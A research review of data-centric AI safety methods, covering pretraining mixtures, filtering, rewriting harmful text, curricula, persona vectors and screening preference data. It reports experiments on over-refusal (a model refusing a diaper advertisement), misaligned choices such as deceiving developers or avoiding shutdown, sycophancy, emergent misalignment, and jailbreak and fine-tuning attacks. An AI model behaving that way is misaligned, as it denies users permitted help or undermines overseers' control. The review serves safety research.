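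A linear probe was trained on each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones, using 8,960 statements about demographic groups from the ToxiGen benchmark. The probes' average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% forum text than in the one trained with none. The forum-trained model also had more heads on which the probes were especially accurate, which matters because steering works best on those heads.

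However, they did not measure entanglement in these models. A probe can become more accurate because the model represents a feature more strongly, even if that feature overlaps with others as much as before. A direct test would compare the toxicity direction with the directions of other features at each level of forum text.

### Toxicity after steering

Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity during text generation. They also tried instructing the models to avoid toxic language and, separately, preference tuning. An automated rater scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

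| Treatment | Forum text | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 0% | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| | 10% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
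| | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Preference tuning | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model with 10% forum text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With any of the treatments it was less toxic, though steering at the same nominal strength damaged its predictions more. Comparing steered models with similar loss is fairer, and the result then depends on the test. The 10% model with medium steering (loss 2.85) was much less toxic than the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88) on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

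Preference tuning provides stronger evidence. It left the two models with nearly the same loss, but the 10% model was less toxic on both tests. Its score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's. Supervised fine-tuning alone made little difference, with ToxiGen scores of 37.6 for the 10% model and 39.3 for the clean one.

Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% forum text. It rose at higher levels but stayed below the clean model's. After preference tuning, the best level was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. The best level probably also depends on the model and the corpus, and Li and colleagues recommend finding it by experiment.

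They also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts. Without steering, these succeeded about 80% of the time whether or not the model had trained on forum text. Strong steering reduced the rate to 46% for the model trained without forum text and 38.5% for the model trained on 10% forum text, but with only 200 prompts, chance could explain the difference between the two models.

### When to introduce safety text

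In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced safety-oriented text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding this text from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until they added it, the models trained only on text rated as safe.

The safety-oriented text came from harmful web pages. A language model rewrote some of them to explain their context and risks, and turned the worst into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. One set of runs also scattered a marker token through text a classifier had rated harmful.

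Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. Fine-tuning even on harmless material like this can weaken a model's refusals. They generated answers with both ordinary and safety-aware decoding. Ordinary decoding draws each token from the ten most likely. Safety-aware decoding extends ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely to produce the harm marker next. The table shows which starting times gave the safest behaviour.

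| Test | Ordinary decoding | Safety-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | Start |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | Start |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | Start |
| Under automatically optimised attacks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The model trained without the safety text was the least safe after pretraining under ordinary decoding. It also answered 6.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on the safety text from the start. The rewritten pages evidently contained useful facts that the safe-only corpus lacked.

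### Probes as a guide to safety

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on last-layer activations to separate safe from harmful web text. The probes worked better when the safety text arrived earlier, especially if the data included the marker. But the models with the clearest separation were not the safest under ordinary decoding.

A model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. Safety-aware decoding uses that detection through the probability the model assigns to the marker coming next. This probably explains why an early start usually worked best with this decoding. However, the probes ranked the models wrongly for optimised attacks.

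The comparison is also partly circular, because the probes' labels came from the same kind of safety rating that determined where the marker appeared in training. A model that learned to predict the marker had therefore already learned much of the distinction the probes tested.

In the forum experiment, Li and colleagues compared probe accuracy only at 0% and 25% forum text, so the probe results could not have shown that steering worked best at 10%. The models also kept getting better at identifying toxic statements as the share of forum text rose, so a developer who used that ability to choose the share would have added too much.

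### Separating timing from amount

Starting earlier also gave a model more safety text. The mixture containing it covered 600 billion tokens when it was introduced at 0% of training, 480 billion at 20%, and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but they conclude that timing matters too because more safety text did not consistently make the models safer. That conclusion does not follow, because there could be a best amount of safety text, as there was for forum text. A better test would give every model the same amount of safety text and vary only the timing.

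In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens and continued its pretraining on 500 million tokens of filtered web text and 500 million tokens of safety text, in either order. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference tuning for helpfulness, which made them refuse less.

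With the same amount of safety text, preference tuning lowered the refusal rate by an average of 21 percentage points when that text had come last, and by 36 points when it had come first. In a related comparison between web text and safety text, the models refused about equally often before preference tuning, so a test at that stage would not have shown the difference.

This may help explain why Sam and colleagues' models did worse without any safety text. It cannot explain why results differed between the three starting times, because the safety text continued until the end of pretraining in all three cases.

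The effect of safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiments shrank when they started from later checkpoints. The advantage of 500 million tokens of safety text over the same amount of web text fell from 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so it did not simply improve the model's judgement. In one pair of models, a probe based on the direction associated with refusal did not clearly distinguish the model trained on safety text from the one trained on web text.

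### Rewriting harmful text

Sam and colleagues took their safety data from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which argues for rewriting harmful text. In one of its examples, the web page for a photograph of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture, and the racism behind it, to a child. The rewrite keeps the historical subject but adds an explanation of why the event was wrong.

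Maini and colleagues also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and added one kind of data at a time. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded after instruction tuning and further fine-tuning on school mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
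| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly more likely to comply. This fits Li and colleagues' view that a model needs some exposure to harmful text, but rewritten text can provide that exposure too. Adding the rewritten text to the safe subset gave the largest single improvement, 10.2 points. Later additions also helped, but the refusal dialogues closely resemble the behaviour being tested, so the gain from them probably didn't require a better understanding of harm. Maini and colleagues did not examine the models' internal representations in this comparison.

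Before the mathematics fine-tuning, all the instruction-tuned models had success rates near zero. The advantage of the safety data was that refusals survived further training.

Rewriting does not always work better than removal. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested both on a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the model's social bias significantly and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic content itself contributed to the bias. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because that model introduced its own biases.

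Rewriting can also work on text as toxic as 4chan posts. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a language model rewrote pairs of posts from the forum's politics board. The rewritten posts had lower toxicity scores than conversations the same model had invented. It would be useful to repeat the forum experiment, training some models with raw posts and others with rewritten ones. If both made toxicity equally easy to suppress, there would be little reason to include the raw posts.

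### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The best evidence for filtering concerns harmful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. For some of the data, a classifier then checked the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay.

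On a four-choice test of related biological knowledge, one filtered model scored 33.9%, compared with 43.6% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. On MMLU, the broad knowledge test, it scored only one point lower than the unfiltered model. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

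Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt. A post-training method that disrupts the activations produced by harmful text prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and included the answer in the prompt.

These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. A model learns precise scientific facts from a small set of documents, so it cannot easily learn them without those documents. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests are general tendencies that need no precise knowledge, so removing some examples does not prevent them.

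To test this, they examined two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and was considerably easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. These results support the distinction, but the models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and no single experiment has compared the two kinds of content in otherwise identical models.

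### Text about how AI systems behave

No one appears to have directly replicated the forum experiment yet. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest larger study, *Alignment Pretraining*, but varied text about AI systems instead of toxic text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between an acceptable action for an AI assistant and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

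| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% |
| With extra examples of misaligned AI | 51% |
| With extra examples of aligned AI | 9% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The added examples made up only about 1% of the training data, though they described situations similar to those in the test. Misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had not generated examples.

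After identical post-training, the model trained with extra examples of misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which early exposure makes unwanted behaviour easier to correct. But timing seems to matter, because some models given these examples only late in training remained more misaligned after post-training. Each condition had only one training run, and guessing would give 50% misaligned choices, so the small rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret.

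Good examples also worked when added late. A model that received them only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, close to the 13.2% for a model that received them throughout. A developer could therefore try this kind of data on an existing model without repeating all of pretraining.

### Which aims favour which approach

Filtering is most useful when the aim is to keep a model from learning specific dangerous facts, especially if the developer will publish the weights and so cannot control how others modify them. Some of that knowledge also has legitimate uses. For models whose weights stay private, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users.

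Rewriting is better suited to subjects that a model should be able to discuss responsibly, such as racist violence. It keeps much of the information and can show the model how to respond, but it takes more computation than deleting text and may pass on the faults of the model that does the rewriting.

The case for keeping raw toxic text is narrower. Keeping it may help a developer who wants to detect toxicity or suppress it through steering or preference tuning, and who can ensure the safeguard stays in place. If someone else can remove the safeguard, the extra toxic text may make the model worse, as it did in Li and colleagues' untreated models.

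## Training order and whether refusal spreads to the wrong task

A model trained to refuse harmful requests often starts to refuse harmless ones as well, a problem called over-refusal. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives the example of SafeLM, a model with refusals in its pretraining data, which declined to design a diaper advertisement because it would not help with anything about children's products. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, propose that the pretraining curriculum is partly responsible. In their experiments, small models that learned two tasks one after the other built partly separate circuits for them, and could later learn to refuse one task with little effect on the other. Models that learned both tasks together used one circuit for both, and refusal of one task spread to the other.

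### Two copying tasks

Each training sequence contained four strings with their answers and a fifth string without one. The answer was either the first or the last symbol of the string, and the model had to work out which from the four examples:

- Copy first: kqzbn:k, fhdsi:f, owrxc:o, vutpl:v, jaegm:? (answer: j)
- Copy last: oebmq:q, ucpiv:v, nrdsa:a, ywhpz:z, gxlkt:? (answer: t)

The models were two-layer transformers trained for 120 passes over 20,000 sequences. Under the shifting mixture, 90% of sequences were copy-last and 10% were copy-first for the first 10 passes. The proportions then moved steadily to 50:50 over the next 80 passes and stayed there. Under the even mixture, the proportions were 50:50 throughout.

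All 100 models trained on the shifting mixture reached at least 90% accuracy on new sequences of both kinds, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the even mixture. The other 78 quickly reached 50% by copying the first or last symbol at random, then reduced their training loss further without getting better at new sequences, which suggests memorisation. Memorisation is not the whole explanation, because the gap remained when every pass used fresh sequences, with 19 of 20 models succeeding on the shifting mixture and none of 20 on the even one. Skewed sampling also shortened the plateau in the experiments with invented biographies.

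### Refusing one task

Bruijns and colleagues then trained the successful models to refuse one of the tasks. In this stage, 90% of the sequences came from that task, with a special refusal token as the correct answer. The other 10% came from the task the models were meant to keep performing, with normal answers.

Models from the shifting mixture learned the refusal and rarely applied it to the other task. Models from the even mixture refused the other task much more often, whichever task they were trained to refuse. This over-refusal was worst early in the refusal training and was largely temporary, as accuracy on the other task later recovered. The models from the even mixture therefore took longer to learn which task to refuse.

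### Evidence for separate circuits

Before any refusal training, the researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average over many inputs to see which components each task needed.

| Accuracy after the ablation | Copy first | Copy last |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting mixture | 2.06% | 99.1% |
| Even mixture | 51.9% | 42.9% |

A model that always copied the last symbol would score 100% on copy-last and about 2% on copy-first, since two symbols drawn at random from 50 match one time in 50. The models trained on the shifting mixture therefore seem to copy the last symbol by default, and second-layer attention switches them to the first symbol when the examples are of copy-first. Models trained on the even mixture have no such default, and without second-layer attention they choose between the two symbols almost at random.

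Ablation shows that a task depends on a component, but not what information passes through it. For activation patching, Bruijns and colleagues took a sequence that the model solved and relabelled its four examples according to the other rule. The fifth string stayed the same, so the model switched to the other answer. They then ran the relabelled sequence again with one part of the second layer restored from the original run, and calculated

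$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{patched}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

A recovery of 100% means that the restored part carries enough information to bring back the original answers.

| Restored part | Shifting: copy first | Shifting: copy last | Even: copy first | Even: copy last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
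| Attention values | 19.7% | 19.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Feed-forward input | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In models trained on the even mixture, the keys, which help determine where attention goes, carried the rule for both tasks. In the other models, copy-first relied mainly on the keys and copy-last mainly on the feed-forward layer. This separation was partial, since restoring the feed-forward input also recovered over half of the copy-first performance. It also varied widely between models, with standard deviations of up to 37 percentage points. The feed-forward input includes the output of second-layer attention, so this patch does not fully isolate the feed-forward layer.

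The researchers repeated the patching after refusal training, this time copying activations from a sequence the model should refuse into one it should answer. In models trained on the even mixture, the keys again caused the refusal, and the feed-forward layer contributed nothing. In the other models, the keys, values and feed-forward layer all contributed. Refusal training seems to reuse the components that already handled the task, which would explain why refusal spreads when two tasks share them.

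The evidence for that last step is mostly correlational, because no experiment changed how separate the circuits were while keeping the curriculum fixed. Across many training settings, two-layer models with more specialised components over-refused less, with a correlation of −0.70. The few models that specialised despite an even mixture also over-refused less, which suggests that the separation matters and not just the curriculum. But in four-layer models the correlation was only −0.21, so specialisation accounted for about 4% of the variation in over-refusal, compared with about half in two-layer models.

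### An artificial language with rules

The second experiment used sentences such as "This person is named Bob, lives in Paris, speaks French". Five rules restricted which attributes could appear together. For example, anyone named Alice had to be a builder, but a higher-priority rule made her a doctor if she had a pet crane. Bruijns and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 400 sentences that followed a rule, 400 that broke one and 400 to which no rule applied.

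The researchers trained 20 models on an even curriculum and 20 on a shifting one. Under the even curriculum, 40% of the sentences broke a rule at every stage of training. Under the shifting curriculum, that share rose from 5% to about 80%, but the total number of rule-breaking sentences was the same. After 800 passes, both groups trained for 200 more passes on sentences that broke no rules.

After training, models in both groups almost never broke a rule when writing sentences freely. The researchers also gave them 250 unfinished sentences that each triggered one rule, such as a sentence about Alice that stopped just before her job. The models from the shifting curriculum gave significantly less probability to rule-breaking words. They also relied more on first-layer attention to the word that triggered the rule, and disabling that attention caused more violations in them than in the other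 models.

Three further curricula help to explain the result:

| Share of rule-breaking sentences | Rule-breaking after the final stage |
|---|---|
| Rising from 5% to about 80% | Low |
| Constant 5% | About equally low |
| Falling from 80% to 5% | High |
| Constant 80% | About equally high |

The rising and falling curricula contained the same amount of rule-breaking text, so the difference in their results is good evidence that order matters. Models trained on the falling curriculum broke fewer rules at the end of pretraining but improved less afterward, so a developer who tested only at the end of pretraining would have chosen the wrong curriculum.

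This result conflicts with Tice and colleagues' suggestion that early exposure to bad examples makes behaviour easier to correct. It also concerns a different problem from over-refusal, because the final stage taught the models to follow rules everywhere and there was no second task to protect.

### From copying tasks to language models

The main copying comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because copy-first made up about a third of the shifting mixture, averaged over the whole run, but half of the even one. A follow-up trained five models on each of two constant mixtures, 85:15 and 15:85. All of them learned both tasks and showed less over-refusal, so the mixture does not need to change during training. Bruijns and colleagues think any strong imbalance makes a model learn the more common task first, in which case the order of learning would still matter.

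The refusal comparison also leaves out 78 of the 100 models from the even mixture. The 22 that succeeded may be unusual, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. A fairer comparison would use training settings under which nearly all models succeed with either mixture, and the researchers found a few such settings. The paper also gives the number of runs per condition as 100 in the main text but 30 in an appendix.

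A more serious limitation is that the tasks conflict by design, since every string has two possible answers and only the examples show which is right. Harmful and harmless requests, by contrast, usually differ in content. A language model also learns many overlapping skills, and its pretraining text does not come divided into tasks to refuse and tasks to keep.

Experiments on larger models give better evidence that overlap causes interference. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters on one task and tested them on another. Performance on the second task tended to fall further when the two tasks shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the lost performance, so the overlap was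 at least partly responsible.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied over-refusal directly in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training a model to refuse prompt $x$ changes its probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to

$$K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top},$$

where $z$ is the model's logits. $K$ is large when the same weights affect both outputs in similar ways. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones with similar wording, such as "How to kill a python process". Lu, Xu and colleagues therefore added a stage before refusal training that pushed the activations for the two groups apart. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% instead of 34%, while its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed (94% instead of 95%). Adding the same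 harmless prompts to ordinary fine-tuning raised the OR-Bench figure only to 53%.

This supports the idea that separating representations before refusal training reduces over-refusal, although a special loss function produced the separation, not data order. Real models may need more than one separation. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that wrongly refused queries lie close to the non-harmful wording of harmful training examples, and *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) argues that no single direction captures over-refusal across tasks.

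It is much less certain whether pretraining order creates the separation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that, in models with up to 13 billion parameters, tasks with similar internal representations tend to follow similar learning trajectories. But the similar representations may cause the similar trajectories rather than result from them.

### The closest tests in pretrained models

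No published experiment seems to have varied the order of a language model's pretraining data, compared the resulting circuits and measured refusals of ordinary requests. Sam and colleagues found slightly fewer such refusals when safety text entered pretraining earlier, but they did not keep the amount of safety text constant or analyse circuits.

The closest test of training order comes from post-training. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, taught chat models to refuse both questions they could not answer and unsafe requests. The table shows the percentage of safe prompts that the models wrongly refused.

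| Further training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 35.3 | 82.8 |
| Knowledge refusals only | 59.6 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Safety refusals only | 12.4 | 20.4 | 79.6 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2 | 18.2 | 32.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8 | 65.8 | 84.2 |
| Both shuffled together | 16.0 | 22.4 | 35.8 |

Order made a large difference, but shuffling worked almost as well as the better order. If learning tasks together generally made refusal spread, shuffling should have done worse. A simpler explanation is that the last dataset had the most effect, since the safety data also discouraged needless refusals. This fits the Llama and Qwen results well, but not Gemma's, where safety training alone hardly helped. The experiment is only a loose analogue, because both tasks involved refusing and the models had already been pretrained. Son and colleagues did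 not compare the internal mechanisms that the different orders produced.

A pretraining test with circuit measurements is feasible. Chen, Cheng and colleagues ran one in *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), though they did not measure refusal. They trained 160-million-parameter models on the same texts in different orders and tested the steps of an induction-like circuit separately. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they moved 1.2 billion tokens, chosen partly with the scores from *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, to the start of training. The model reached the ordinary run's final validation performance after 82 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and was still ahead at the end.

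### What a direct test would need

A direct test would train models on the same documents in different orders. The documents would include two related kinds of text that later refusal training should treat differently, such as instructions for making poisons and advice on treating poisoning. One group of models would see the two kinds evenly mixed throughout. A second group would see mostly the first kind early and mostly the second kind late, and a third would see the reverse. Another group could train on a constant but uneven mixture to show whether imbalance alone is enough to make refusal spread, though it would need different total amounts of each kind. All the models should finish with the same stretch of ordinary text, so that the results don't simply reflect what each model saw last.

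*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) is a useful model for the controls, although it concerns instruction tuning. Each pair of runs used the same examples, steps and random seeds in a different order, and a shuffled version served as a comparison. With three seeds per order, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about two percentage points or more. One order beat shuffling by 7.75 points, but a map of how the datasets affected one another did not generally predict which order would work better. Measurements of circuit overlap could also fail to predict the effect of order, so researchers should record their predictions before the refusal training begins.

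That training should be identical for every model. The researchers would then compare over-refusal between models that refuse harmful requests at the same rate, because a model can over-refuse less by refusing fewer requests of every kind. To test the proposed cause, they could freeze the shared components in some models, as Li, Sen and colleagues did, and see whether refusal still spreads.

A version that needs less compute could extend the experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, who continued training from existing checkpoints with the safety text either first or last. Adding a shuffled condition, the same final stretch of web text for every condition, and measurements of circuit overlap would cover much of the design without a full pretraining run. Training would need to start from an early checkpoint, because safety text had little effect on later ones.

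## Screening post-training data with internal measurements

Post-training datasets are small compared with a pretraining corpus, so it is practical for researchers to remove examples and retrain. Several groups have done this for traits that matter for safety, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They measure the trait inside a model, use the measurement to screen the data, retrain, and test the behaviour. Screening works well when recognisable examples cause the trait, but it often fails when the model had the trait before that stage of training.

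### A direction for a character trait

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) treats a character trait as a direction in a model's activations. The user supplies the name and a short description of the trait. An automated pipeline then generates prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that elicit its opposite, and records the model's activations as it answers. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

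$$v=\bar a_{\text{trait}}-\bar a_{\text{no trait}}.$$

The researchers used the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). To check that a vector controls its trait, they added it to the model's activations while the model was writing. With the sycophancy vector, the model flattered the user, and with the evil vector, it began to describe unethical acts.

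The same vector can predict what a training example will do. If $y$ is the training answer to prompt $x$, and $y'$ is the answer the model would give by itself, the projection difference is

$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],$$

where $a$ is the model's activation on that answer. Suppose a training answer measures 3 along the sycophancy direction. If the model's own answer measures 1, the difference is 2 and training should make the model more sycophantic. If its own answer already measures 3, the difference is 0 and the example has nothing new to teach it about flattery.

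Anthropic first tested this on datasets built to cause bad traits. One contained school mathematics problems with mistakes in the answers, and training on it made the models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow, flawed training data leads to bad behaviour in general. The projections predicted well which datasets would induce which traits.

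The researchers then used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They trained separate models on the examples with the highest projection differences, those with the lowest, and a random selection. The models trained on the high examples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and the models trained on the low examples usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait, so the vectors detected something a reader might miss. For instance, requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

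The comparison with random examples is good, but training on the extremes of a dataset is an easier test than cleaning the dataset. A developer who removes the worst tenth still trains on the rest, which may contain weaker signs of the same trait.

### Attributing a concept to training examples

Projection difference doesn't account for how an example would change the weights. Influence functions do, but they usually target the loss on a particular test answer, so they tend to favour training examples that share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the influence-function formula but changes the target to the strength of a concept, $v^{\top}a(x)$, where $v$ can be a persona vector, a linear probe or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. For the test text, it uses the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly.

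They also showed how cheaper methods follow from this formula. Ignoring curvature removes the inverse Hessian. Ignoring how the weights connect one text's activations to another's then leaves

$$-v^{\top}\nabla_{a}\mathcal{L}(z),$$

which measures whether the loss on training example $z$ pushes the activations along $v$. That push points roughly from the model's own answer towards the training answer, which gives the projection difference. Dropping the model's own answer as well leaves the vector filter, the projection of the training answer alone. The saving in time is large:

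| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two figures do not include estimating the curvature, which takes further time and memory.

To compare the rankings, Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half harmless examples and half one kind of bad example: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on each dataset, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. A language model then rated the answers for evil. Concept Influence separated good from bad examples best on all four datasets. The projection methods also beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. On mathematical mistakes,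 the vector filter sometimes failed completely. The text of a wrong calculation isn't overtly evil, so a method that examines only the text's activations can easily miss the effect of training on it.

The ranking of methods was less clear for other traits and models. Projection difference was the best way to reduce sycophancy on two of the datasets, and the vector filter did well with Llama 3.1.

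Training on only the worst 10–20% of the data could produce a more evil model than training on all of it. For insecure code, FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* gives evil scores of about 1% after training on the full dataset and 10% after training on the selected part.

A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning an earlier Qwen model on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. A comparison with a random 5% would show how much of this comes from the ranking, since a shorter run also changes a model less. This setting was also the best of many. The researchers measured only evil and conversational ability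 in this test, so they would have missed a change in sycophancy or over-refusal, for example.

### Cleaning a released preference dataset

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) ran a stricter test in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. They studied a fault that nobody had planted. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after preference tuning it complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

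They collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints differed and averaged the difference in activations between the compliant answer and the refusal to get a direction for the fault. They then computed the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

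They then repeated preference tuning from the same starting checkpoint on altered data and measured harmful compliance on 120 prompts from real conversations:

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Removing the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swapping preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Removing all answers by the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

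Xiao and Aranguri compared their ranking with random removal, a language model that rated toxicity, and a gradient-based method. Their ranking worked best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the language model and the gradient-based method did better when they removed the fewest pairs. Scoring the whole dataset with their method cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model.

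Removing the pairs did not harm mathematics, instruction following or answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, but swapping the answers slightly lowered the mathematics score. This result is the most convincing success for screening, because the data were real, the retraining repeated the developer's own procedure, and the final test measured the model's answers instead of its activations.

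### Finding what a preference dataset teaches

Xiao and Aranguri looked for a fault they already knew about, whereas Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, searched a preference dataset for any faults before training on it. They used Dolci, the Allen Institute for AI's dataset for Olmo 3.

They ran each answer through a sparse autoencoder and grouped the features that tend to occur together into 814 concepts. For each of about 260,000 pairs, they calculated a score $u_{i,m}$, which is positive if more features of concept $m$ appear in the preferred answer of pair $i$ than in the rejected one. They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by subject, without regard to which answer was preferred. For each group $B_k$, they compared the average score inside and outside it:

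$$\Delta_{k,m}=\underset{i\in B_k}{\mathrm{mean}}\;u_{i,m}-\underset{i\notin B_k}{\mathrm{mean}}\;u_{i,m}.$$

Subtracting the average for pairs outside a group removes patterns common to the whole dataset, such as a preference for longer answers. If refusal has a strongly negative value in a group of dangerous requests, the pairs in that group favour compliance more than the rest of the data does.

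Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on Dolci and checked whether its answers changed as predicted. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation between concepts ($R^2=0.9$). Predictions from a related method, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Both methods found that Dolci rewarded unwanted behavior. It rewarded complying with some unsafe requests, flattering people who had speculative physics theories, and linking to support services that mostly did not exist.

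To block such lessons, the researchers tried removing examples or individual tokens. They also tried reward shaping, which leaves the data alone and subtracts a measurement of the unwanted concept from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y).$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the concept in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. A negative $\lambda$ rewards the concept. Anthropic developed a third approach, preventative steering, which adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait during training and removes it afterward, so the model can fit bad examples without changing its character. Anthropic found that this limited the traits with almost no loss of general ability, whereas steering against them after training made the models less capable.

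Bhalla and colleagues compared each altered run with the model before preference tuning and with ordinary preference tuning. The results varied a great deal by trait:

| Target | Most successful method | Effect on the target | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type, emoji and other formatting | Token removal or reward shaping | Mostly returned to the earlier rate | Other kinds of formatting fell too |
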